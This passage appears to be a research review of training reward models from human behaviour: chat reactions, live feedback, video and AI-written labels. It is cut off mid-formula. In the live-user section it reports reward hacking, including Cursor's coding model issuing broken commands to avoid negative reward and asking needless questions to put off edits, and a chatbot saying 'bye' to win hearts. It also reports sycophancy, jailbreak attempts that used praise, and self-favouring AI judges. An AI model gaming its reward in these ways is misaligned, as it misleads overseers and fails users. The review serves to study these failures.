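In this data, people wrote the requests and the reactions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, and gpt-oss-120b interpreted the reactions. The only human part of each label is therefore the reaction, as interpreted by a model.

Some labels may depend even less on the user. The sorting instructions, which the paper prints in full, allow the labelling model to assess the answer itself when the user's message is unclear, and to mark a good answer as positive and a poor one as rejected. A label made this way records the model's judgement, so the reward model learns nothing about the user from it.

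Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their figures suggest it could matter. In the first sample, negative reactions outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1, so positive reactions made up about 6% of non-neutral reactions. If 12,310 examples increased the positive group by 29%, that group already had about 42,000 examples, or nearly a quarter of the data at that stage. The broader category of positive engagement must explain some of this higher share, and the labelling model's opinion of the answers may explain some of the rest.

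### How well the reward model judges

The table shows how often WildReward and three conventional reward models picked the better answer. RM-Bench Hard tests whether a model can ignore length and style and choose the factual answer.

| Test | WildReward (8 billion parameters) | ArmoRM (8 billion) | InternLM2 (20 billion) | INF-ORM (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 55.8 | 62.8 | 54.0 |
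| Correct answers | 65.6 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 64.2 |
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 95.1 |

WildReward did best on the first two tests, and Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. This is plausible, but the labelling model could have produced the same effect by assessing some of the answers itself. WildReward's lead on RM-Bench Hard is also smaller against InternLM2 than against the much larger INF-ORM.

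WildReward scores lower on RewardBench than seven of the eight reward models in the comparison. That may not matter much, because Frick and colleagues found that agreement with Arena voters better predicts whether a reward model will train a good chatbot. WildReward ranks in the middle on that measure, with 62.5% agreement. A model of similar size reached 62.8% after training on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs, roughly four times as many examples as the 186,000 sorted reactions used to train WildReward.

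Peng and colleagues also built two series of training sets, matched in size, with ten times as many distinct users in one series as in the other. The reward models trained on data from more users did better at every size. They conclude that diverse users give more robust feedback, but more users probably also bring more varied requests, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The gap between WildReward's scores for two responses also helps predict whether it ranks them correctly. On the roughly half of RM-Bench Normal pairs where the gap was largest, it was right 87% of the time. A developer could accept those rankings and pay people to judge only the pairs with closer scores, using old data to reduce the number of new comparisons.

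Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy using preference pairs. When the policy kept writing new answers during training and WildReward picked the best and worst of every eight, its score on Arena Hard rose from 55.7 to 63.5. With ArmoRM picking instead, it rose to 57.7. When WildReward chose pairs from answers written before training, the score did not improve (55.4). This fits the theory that a policy needs judgements of its current outputs, though WildReward also had only four of these earlier answers per prompt to choose from, rather than eight. GPT-4o-mini judged the results, so it is not known whether people would prefer the new policy.

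### Complaints about refusals

The 572 corrections are 0.3% of the training data but had a very large effect. The researchers trained four versions of a smaller, 4-billion-parameter WildReward. The table shows how often each preferred a refusal when the request was harmful and a helpful answer when it was harmless.

| Training data | Harmful request: prefers the refusal | Harmless request: prefers the answer |
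|---|---|---|
| All steps | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without the 572 corrections | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without the recovered approval | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without either | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Without the corrections, the reward model scored an answer above a refusal almost regardless of what the user had asked for. With them, it recognised most proper refusals but also scored a refusal above a helpful answer in 28% of the harmless cases.

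Refusals are rare in these logs. Liu and colleagues found them in about 2.5% of the LMSYS answers they sampled and in fewer than 1% of the WildChat ones. But users who are refused have a strong reason to object, and the reward model's training data contains little else about refusals, which is probably why a few hundred labels could change so much. The labelling model, itself an AI system, classified which refusals were proper. Its labels overrode users' reactions, so the reward model learned the opposite of what those reactions indicated.

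The corrections in the pipeline behind WildReward also cover only complaints, and no step checks whether an answer deserved its praise. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than other requests. In some of the conversations they read, users praised models for complying with requests that the models should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it.

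### Whether the content of a complaint helps

WildReward reduces each reaction to one of four levels, which loses a lot of detail. For example, a user who writes "I asked for Python, not C++" has said exactly what was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could use this detail. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that users had complained about, showing it only the original request for some and also the complaint for others. An existing reward model then compared the two kinds of replacement.

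On the LMSYS conversations, replacement answers that used the user's complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. This is partly because an answer rewritten to suit one user can fit the original question worse.

They also trained small chatbots on the replacements. The table shows the scores GPT-4 gave Mistral-7B after it was trained on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones.

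| Training answers from GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.1 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, written from scratch | 6.0 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, using the complaint | 6.3 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped a little on the short questions but hurt performance considerably on the hard ones. Imitating a stronger model's answers to random requests produced nearly all of the improvement, without using users' reactions. Liu and colleagues also got mixed results from the simplest method, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Another small chatbot, Vicuna-7B, got worse on WildBench.

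Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the graders caused much of this disappointing result. They used four methods to insert an error into good answers to 500 difficult questions, then asked models to repair the answers with and without a comment explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the answers without the comment and 96% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 43% and 78%. Being told only that something was wrong also helped both models.

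The next experiment used complaints from real conversations. Gemini resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 89% after seeing it. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%. A model that reads a complaint will be better at resolving it, so the gains partly measure the ability to follow instructions. These measurements are also shaky, because the AI system that decided whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

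The researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem. In real conversations, it preferred the fixed answer in 34% of Gemini Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. With inserted errors, where the correct verdict is much more certain, it did so in 55% and 81%. The judge tended to miss the errors that a model of similar ability couldn't repair unaided. If this holds up, users' reactions carry information that AI judges lack, and AI judges are poor at measuring it. Several results in this field, including WildReward's policy training, depend on AI judges.

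Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out both the reward model and the rewriting. Their method computes the probability of each token of a logged answer twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added. The training signal is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

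where x is the conversation, o the user's next message, yᵢ the token and y₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens before it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. The extra words now look less likely. If the probability of one of them drops from 50% to 5%, its signal is −2.3, and training makes the policy less likely to write it. When the next message changes the subject, the signal stays close to zero.

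Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had chosen because the users gave feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard maths and coding requests rose from 14.0 to 15.5. When they used 14,000 random conversations instead, the win rate reached 50.7% and the maths and coding score fell to 13.4. The gains are small, and about half of the AlpacaEval gain came from the choice of conversations.

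Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of those answers came from GPT-3.5, which is weaker than Qwen3-4B. Old logs therefore contain old models' answers, and developers need users' reactions to identify which parts to avoid. In this method the policy interprets the reactions itself, so if it misinterprets a complaint, it will learn the wrong lesson.

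### When users say nothing

Most people who like an answer don't write anything about it. Wang and colleagues proposed the copy-and-preference model to account for these people and tested it on three datasets of rated answers, without involving users. They converted the ratings into likes and dislikes, then hid some of the likes to simulate people who like an answer but don't copy it.

The experiments measured success with R², which is 1 if the scores match the true labels perfectly and 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated, a reward model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked reached 0.15. The corrected method reached 0.52, and the best of 14 other methods reached 0.48. On HelpSteer the corresponding figures were 0.12, 0.31 and 0.28. The correction helped most when few liked answers were copied. As the share of liked answers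 that were copied rose from 10% to 90%, the corrected method's lead over the uncorrected model on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10.

These results show that the method can recover missing likes, but they are weaker evidence about the bias towards formats that people copy. In the simulation, the chance that a user acted depended on whether they liked the answer, and the researchers then hid likes at random. The simulation did not make tables easier to copy than paragraphs.

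### Tests on live users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on users' reactions to Meta's chatbot, without any such correction. Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, but only about one answer in a thousand gets one. The researchers labelled answers with a heart as positive and all others as negative, and trained on a million examples, chosen so that 10% were positive. A heart is already a label, so no AI system interprets the reaction.

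Across ten versions of the chatbot that the company had already tested on users, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then used the reward model, along with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, to train new versions, and randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
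|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when they are about to leave. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. The theory predicts this when a developer treats silence as dislike. OpenAI ran into a related problem in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic.

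The gain in hearts came mostly from a warmer tone and was largest in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also penalised proper refusals, as WildReward did before its corrections. Filtering the data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left the biased examples in and relied on the safety reward model to offset their effect.

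Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI programmer called Composer, went further in 2026 by routinely training on live user interactions. The company turns users' interactions with the current model into rewards, trains on them and can release a new version every five hours, so the data is always on-policy. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

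Cursor's post also describes two ways the model exploited its reward. It learned to issue broken commands, which avoided a negative reward, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Frequent retraining might not have corrected either habit, because users can't reject an edit the model never made.

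## Experiments with recorded video and gameplay

A video of a person opening a cupboard doesn't include anyone's reaction, as votes and chat logs do. It also lacks a second version to compare it with and a record of the commands a robot would need to do the same thing. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed that developers could still learn from such footage through unsupervised learning or paid annotation.

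Researchers have since tried three ways of getting a reward from video. They have rewarded an agent for behaviour that a video predictor expects, rewarded it for resembling a demonstration, and used AI models to attach preference labels to clips.

### Rewarding what a video predictor expects

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict the next frame of expert footage, then froze it and used its predictions as a reward. They called the method VIPER. At each step the agent receives

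$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

where x₁ to xₜ are the frames so far, p is the probability that the predictor gives to the frame that actually came next, and the last term is a bonus for exploring, with weight β. If the predictor gives one possible next frame a probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, the first term is −0.7 for one and −3.0 for the other.

The bonus is needed because the most probable footage can be very different from typical footage. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will practically never occur. An agent that only maximises probability looks for footage that is similarly probable but atypical. When Escontrela and colleagues removed the bonus, the agent's behaviour collapsed.

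The researchers tested VIPER on 28 tasks. Fifteen involved controlling simulated bodies, seven were Atari games and six used a simulated robot arm. Agents trained with VIPER did slightly worse than agents trained on the true reward on the control tasks, and nearly as well on Atari. They did better on the robot tasks, because the true reward there arrives only after a long series of correct actions, while VIPER gives feedback at every step. VIPER was also used to train one robot arm on a task that the predictor's training videos showed only a different arm performing.

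But this footage came from software, not people. The experts were agents already trained on the true reward, and Escontrela and colleagues kept the best 50 or 100 of every 1,000 episodes. For the robot arm, a planning program with full knowledge of the scene made 100 demonstrations per task. The paper lists the reliance on expert footage from the agent's own environment as a limitation, since such footage is rarely available.

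VIPER's failures come from rewarding whatever resembles the expert footage. A robot arm starts slowly, so consecutive frames of the footage look almost identical, and the predictor gave high scores to an arm that stayed still. Using only every fourth frame fixed this. In Pong, the expert never conceded a point, so the footage never showed a scoreboard with a point for the opponent. Once the opponent scored, the rewards became noisy and the agent played erratically. Hiding the scoreboard helped.

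### Comparing an attempt with a demonstration

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, used video that really does show people. They started with a vision-language model, which learns to match video with text, that had already trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday things. This model turns any video or sentence into a list of numbers, and clips with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent's reward is zero until the end of an attempt, when it receives

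$$R = z_d \cdot z_v$$

where z_v is the list for the video of the attempt and z_d is the list for the demonstration. The dot product is larger when the two lists point the same way. The demonstration can be a single video or a phrase such as "robot closing green drawer".

In simulated kitchens and workbenches, agents trained with RoboCLIP did two to three times as well as agents trained by two inverse reinforcement learning methods with the same single demonstration, even though those methods had the advantage of receiving the exact state of the simulation instead of a video. RoboCLIP also beat them when the demonstrations were an animated hand pressing a button, an animated hand opening a drawer, and a phone video of someone opening a fridge.

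On harder tasks, the robot sometimes reached for the right object but failed to complete the task. It also copied irrelevant details. In one demonstration the arm twirled its wrist while opening a cabinet, so the trained agent twirled too, missed the handle and pushed the door open near its hinge. Sontakke and colleagues also used the true reward to choose which version of each agent to keep, which a developer with only a video couldn't do, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

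Still images can be enough for some goals. In *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated humanoid for matching a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", as judged by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In their experiments, the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest version of CLIP, and it never learned to stand on one leg competently. Sontakke and colleagues found that CLIP gave no useful signal on their own tasks, which involved movements such as pressing a button rather than poses visible in one picture.

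### Attaching preference labels to video

A developer who wants preference pairs can ask a model to label the videos. *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VideoPrefer, a dataset of 135,000 preference choices about 54,000 videos. For each of 14,000 prompts, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated four videos from 1 to 5 on quality and on how well they followed the prompt. On an earlier set of human judgements, GPT-4V picked the same video as people 69.65% of the time, and qualified human annotators agree with one another about 70% of the time.

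The dataset contains very little real human footage, although Wu and colleagues present its inclusion as a strength. About 12,900 of the prompts came from a collection of requests to video generators, and AI models made all four videos for each. The remaining thousand or so prompts came from captions of real clips, and one of the four videos for each was real. By these counts, about 2% of the videos are real.

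The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on VideoPrefer, called VideoRM, picked the video that people preferred 66.4% of the time, averaged over three human-labelled test sets. A version trained on human labels did so 65.8% of the time, one trained on both 67.5%, and the best existing reward model for still images 59.9%. People also compared the videos that different reward models selected from 32 candidates, and VideoRM's won 62% to 72% of the time against those of four other models.

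These are good results for improving video generators, which was the researchers' goal. They show little about learning from human behaviour, because the real clips serve as examples of good-looking footage and the labels don't depend on whether the people in them acted well.

### Game agents that first learned from human play

Game recordings have an advantage over ordinary video because the game also stores the player's button presses. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used 9,875 hours of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team game by a Microsoft studio. Players begin on a small island and run to one of three pads that launch them towards the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always used a particular pad, and trained it in the same stages as a chatbot.

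| Data | What the agent could do afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | Reach a pad in 0% of attempts |
| 9,875 hours of ordinary play | Reach a pad in 56% of attempts, most often the middle one |
| 300 selected successful runs, 100 per pad | Reach a pad in 89%, spread more evenly |
| Comparisons of the agent's own runs | Consistently reach the chosen pad |

Ordinary play taught the agent to move around but gave it no reason to choose one pad, since players use all three. It also helped in the later stages. An agent trained only on the 300 selected runs failed about 20% of the time, twice as often as one trained first on ordinary play and then on those runs. A reward model built on the imitating agent predicted more than 90% of held-out choices after training on about 100 comparisons, which the researchers estimate a person could label in less than an hour.

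However, those comparisons came from a rule, not from people. The rule ranked runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another, and faster runs above slower ones. Human judgements would be less consistent.

The selected runs also caused a problem. The agent easily learned to use the left-hand pad, but after a day of training it reached the right-hand pad only about 40% of the time. Imitating the 300 runs had narrowed its behaviour, and it almost never went to that pad from the starting points on the right, so the reward model had almost no successes there to reinforce. Jelley and colleagues solved this by first training the agent to imitate the top-scoring 20% of its own recorded runs. This is a small example of the limit Ferbach and colleagues proved, that selection can't add behaviour the policy never produces.

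### Robot rewards from first-person video

Two large public collections, Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, contain video of housework filmed with head-worn cameras. Researchers usually get a reward from this footage by scoring frames according to when they occur. If a video ends with a closed drawer, a frame near the end gets a higher reward than one near the start.

Judging a frame's distance from the goal by the time left to reach it assumes that people work steadily. But people pause or stop to answer the phone, which makes every earlier frame look further from the goal than it was. The footage also contains few failures, so a reward model can learn to recognise the right sort of movement without learning to tell whether it worked.

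Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, tried to avoid both problems by rewarding the movement of objects. They trained a model on human videos of a task to predict where points on the relevant object will move next. The robot's reward at each step is

$$r_t = \sum_i \max\big(\cos(\Delta p_i^{\text{predicted}}, \Delta p_i^{\text{observed}}),\, 0\big)$$

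where Δpᵢ is the movement of point i, and the cosine is 1 if the two movements have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A robot that misses the microwave's handle and pulls anyway gets nothing, because the door hasn't moved.

For each task, a real robot learned from ten demonstrations and then practised 100 times, which took an hour to an hour and a half. The table compares this reward with VIP, an older reward model based on distance in time. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with 20 test attempts per run.

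| Task | Before practice | After practice with the motion reward | After practice with VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 57% | 22% |

Practising with VIP made the robot worse. VIP gave the robot some reward for continuing the motion after missing the microwave's handle. In one cloth-folding run, the robot skipped picking up the cloth and moved its gripper straight to where a successful fold ends.

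The comparison isn't entirely fair, because VIP is a general model and the motion reward needs a new model for each task. For the same reason, this experiment can't show how well the reward would work on a task it hadn't seen. The title refers to human preferences, but nobody in the videos expressed any. Verghese and Atkeson assume that people moved each object the way they wanted to, which is reasonable for folding a cloth.

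### How well reward models judge unseen tasks

General reward models for robots learn from many tasks, and most take an instruction and a video as input. Several are trained partly on human video. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on about 3,400 hours of footage from robots, simulations and first-person cameras. People marked the frames where each step of a task began and ended, and every step counts equally towards progress, however long it took. The model judged progress with 92.8% accuracy. After the researchers adapted it to a new task with one demonstration, a robot that had almost never succeeded reached 95% success in about 150 attempts.

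Robo-Dopamine also has an optional defence against the confident scores that reward models give to unfamiliar inputs. It estimates progress once from the starting point and once from the goal. These estimates tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and when they disagree, the system gives the new score less weight.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, along with human videos, simulations and many failed attempts. They created preference pairs without asking people to compare videos. They ranked an expert's attempt above a failed one, a video that matches its instruction above one of a different task, and a video of someone putting a cup away above the same video followed by part of it in reverse, in which the cup comes back out.

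To test whether Robometer could judge unseen situations, the researchers recorded 976 new attempts at three institutions. The table shows how well four reward models ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The score is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 if the order is no better than chance and −1 if every pair is reversed. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The last column is from a separate test of detecting failures in 100 robot attempts.

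| Reward model | Training video | Ranking | Failure detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Robots, simulation and people | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | Robots | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Robo-Dopamine | Robots, simulation and people | 0.45 | – |
| VLAC | Robots and people | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The ranking scores suggest that these models can often, but not reliably, tell success from failure in new places. Robo-Dopamine might have done better with the picture of the goal it normally receives. The failure scores are harder to interpret because 70 of the 100 attempts were failures. F1 combines the share of failures that a model catches with the share of its failure predictions that are correct. If F1 was computed for failures, as the name of the test implies, a model that called every attempt a failure would score about 0.82.

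Human video doesn't explain the ranking, since a model trained only on robots came second and VLAC came last. The main experiments in *Robometer* remove other parts of the training, but not the human video. A version trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31 on ranking. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it further to 0.64. Scores barely changed (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94) on a more common test, which checks whether a model's scores rise steadily during a successful video. A model could pass that test by learning that later frames are better.

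In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about failures using only robot footage. They had 45,000 training examples. AI models made many of the unsuccessful ones by writing a new instruction that didn't match a successful video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure to "clean the pot". Other unsuccessful examples were successful videos cut short. Without these examples, the average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

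They then compared 22 models on 2,831 examples whose original task descriptions were absent from the training data, and people checked every label. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, against 0.69 for GPT-5 mini. Its rewards were good enough to train a real robot on two unseen tasks, although a person's were better:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
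|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 attempts per figure, the gap on the drawer is only two attempts, but the gap on the toy is five.

### How the 2018 proposal turned out

Unsupervised learning has been useful mainly as preparation for further training, as it was with text. *Ego Guidance* (2026) found that learning to predict what happens next in first-person human video improved a robot's performance on unfamiliar tasks, and that more video improved it further. A robot still needs data about its own body. The model in *EgoVLA* (2025), trained on human videos, failed every task on a humanoid robot until it had also trained on robot demonstrations.

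Imitation can sometimes cross this gap without a reward model. In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) converted first-person video into a description of how hands and objects interact. Robots that learned from 30 minutes of this video per task succeeded 92.5% of the time on four tasks. But a person wearing camera glasses recorded the video for the experiment, so the result isn't evidence that existing footage would work.

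In 2018, Leike and colleagues estimated that describing films hour by hour would cost about $50 million. Most annotation has used cheaper methods. Most labels come from the timing of the video, a rule or another AI model. Tan and colleagues used human annotators, but their 3,400 hours of footage is less than 1% of the length of the film library in the 2018 estimate, and the annotators marked steps in a task without judging whether anyone should have done the task.

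There is less evidence that human video alone is a good source of rewards. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that several of the strongest results on robot feedback don't show whether feedback learned from first-person human video would bring the same benefits. It recommends testing reward models on failed attempts and on recoveries, where a person may have to undo earlier work to make progress.

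The tasks in these experiments also have visible outcomes, such as an open drawer or a folded cloth. The films in the 2018 proposal are mostly about how people should act, for example whether a woman should have told her brother about some money, and none of these reward models learned to judge that.

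## Experiments with labels written by models

In several of the experiments above, a model supplied part of the label. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and gpt-oss-120b sorted the reactions of WildChat users. A developer can go further and ask a language model which of two answers is better, then train the reward model on its choices. Researchers call this AI feedback.

### How AI feedback works

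Anthropic researchers introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) to make a chatbot harmless without paying people to compare harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles and used it in two stages. First, the chatbot answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against one principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. Then the chatbot wrote two answers to each request, and a language model picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these picks and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the chatbot further.

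The label can include the labelling model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives answer A an 80% chance of being the better one. The loss for the pair is then

$$\text{loss} = -0.8 \ln P(A \succ B) - 0.2 \ln P(B \succ A)$$

This loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 80%, which happens when its two scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.4. A person who simply picks A does not provide a probability.

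Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI labels with human ones in *RLAIF*, short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. When the two policies were compared directly, raters preferred each equally often. Because people did the rating, the result doesn't depend on one model's approval of another. Summarising a short post is a narrow task, though, and the result is little evidence of how well AI labels work on subjects where the labelling model is often wrong.

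### Forty million recycled pairs

Models have since labelled much of the public preference data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. More than 99% of the original 40 million pairs contain a prompt or an answer that a language model wrote.

The raw data was a poor teacher. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9% on seven tests, slightly below one trained on the best single dataset (69.4%). So the team built a process in which a small amount of human work guides a large amount of machine work:

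1. **Human labels.** Annotators judged a small set of pairs under strict written rules.
2. **Finding weak spots.** The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the human-labelled set. For each human-labelled pair, they looked at the probability p that the reward model gave to the human choice. If p was 50% or less, they fetched the eight most similar unchecked pairs. Otherwise they fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair with p at 70% brought in three more and one at 95% brought in one.
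3. **Machine labels.** Several language models voted on the fetched pairs, after reading similar pairs that people had already judged.

Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. For the rest, the team used no more human labour. They trained a second reward model on the human labels alone, then used both reward models and the voting language models to decide which pairs to keep.

Liu and colleagues say that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. At the pace they report, 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, the total would be nearer 100,000, or 0.4% of the final data. Checking 100,000 pairs at their cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each would come to $10,000 to $70,000.

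In a test of the first round, adding pairs that people had filtered raised the average score by 2.3 points, while adding pairs that language models had filtered without guidance raised it by 0.1, which may be chance. The people could use search engines and chatbots, and models had checked many factual answers for them beforehand. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while annotators with the full set of tools and instructions improved it by 3.2.

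The team also measured how often different labellers agreed with the human-checked labels:

| Labeller | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, shown similar human-labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The table may understate how well unaided people do, because annotators with AI tools made the standard labels. Those labels probably lean towards the models' opinions, so they are less likely to explain why language models alone did worse than everyone else.

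The finished reward model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on the seven tests, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which is almost nine times as large. It agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 77.3% of the time, whereas the 72-billion-parameter models trained by Wang and colleagues did so less than 70% of the time. Some of this lead may come from training on earlier votes from the same site, which are in public datasets. On the company's own held-out human judgements, the reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

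Liu and colleagues took the pairs whose labels looked wrong from the 14 million rejected pairs, swapped the better and worse answers, and trained on them too. Surprisingly, this raised the average to 88.6%. When people checked a sample of the swapped pairs, they agreed with the swap 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues had argued against discarding disputed votes because those votes record real human preferences. That argument is weaker here, since Liu and colleagues put every originally human-labelled pair into the first stage, so swaps in the much larger second stage overruled earlier machine labels.

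### How developers mix the two kinds of label in 2026

Recent reward models often write an evaluation before they choose, so their training data has to include evaluations. In *EnGRICH* (2026), 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs come with critiques derived from human ones, and the other 48,000 have only a label. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a cheaper method, in which a large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, writes every evaluation. It then discards evaluations whose verdict contradicts the dataset's label, leaving about 109,000 pairs. This removes evaluations that favour the wrong answer, but it also removes every human judgement that differs from Qwen's verdict, much like the filter that Wang and colleagues warned about.

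Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learned how much weight to give each label. They took 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judge the same pairs of responses. They then gave every training example a weight, trained a reward model, calculated how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on a few thousand trusted comparisons, and adjusted the weights to reduce that error. A mixture of human and Gemini labels with learned weights produced a better reward model than either the human labels alone or the same mixture with equal weights.

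The trusted comparisons therefore determine how much the machine labels can influence the reward model. Errors in the machine labels can still affect it in any area those comparisons don't test. Most of the experiments used a small model with half a billion parameters.

### Models that rate their own text higher

An AI labeller often judges text written by itself or a closely related model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, which already contained human summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with one from another source, without being told who wrote which, and picked the better one.

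All three models favoured their own summaries, and the researchers tested whether better quality alone could explain this. Suppose GPT-4 chooses its own summary over GPT-3.5's with 70% confidence, and GPT-3.5 chooses its own over GPT-4's with 50%. If the two judged quality in the same way, these figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so at least one model is favouring itself. The sums in the experiment were also above 100%.

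GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own text. The pattern held when the models were trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own, even when the label was false. This supports the idea that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers say they can't prove it.

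The judgements were also unstable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. They averaged over both orders, but a developer who uses only one order would get noisy labels. The models are old, the task is summarisation, and an earlier study of question answering found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, so the strength of self-preference in current models is uncertain.

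### Judges that favour their own students

Using a different model as the judge may not be enough if the policy was trained on the judge's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the small ones against one another.

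For each student, they compared the share of wins its teacher gave it, W, with the average share from the two teachers in the comparison:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{W_{\text{own teacher}} - W_{\text{average}}}{W_{\text{average}}}$$

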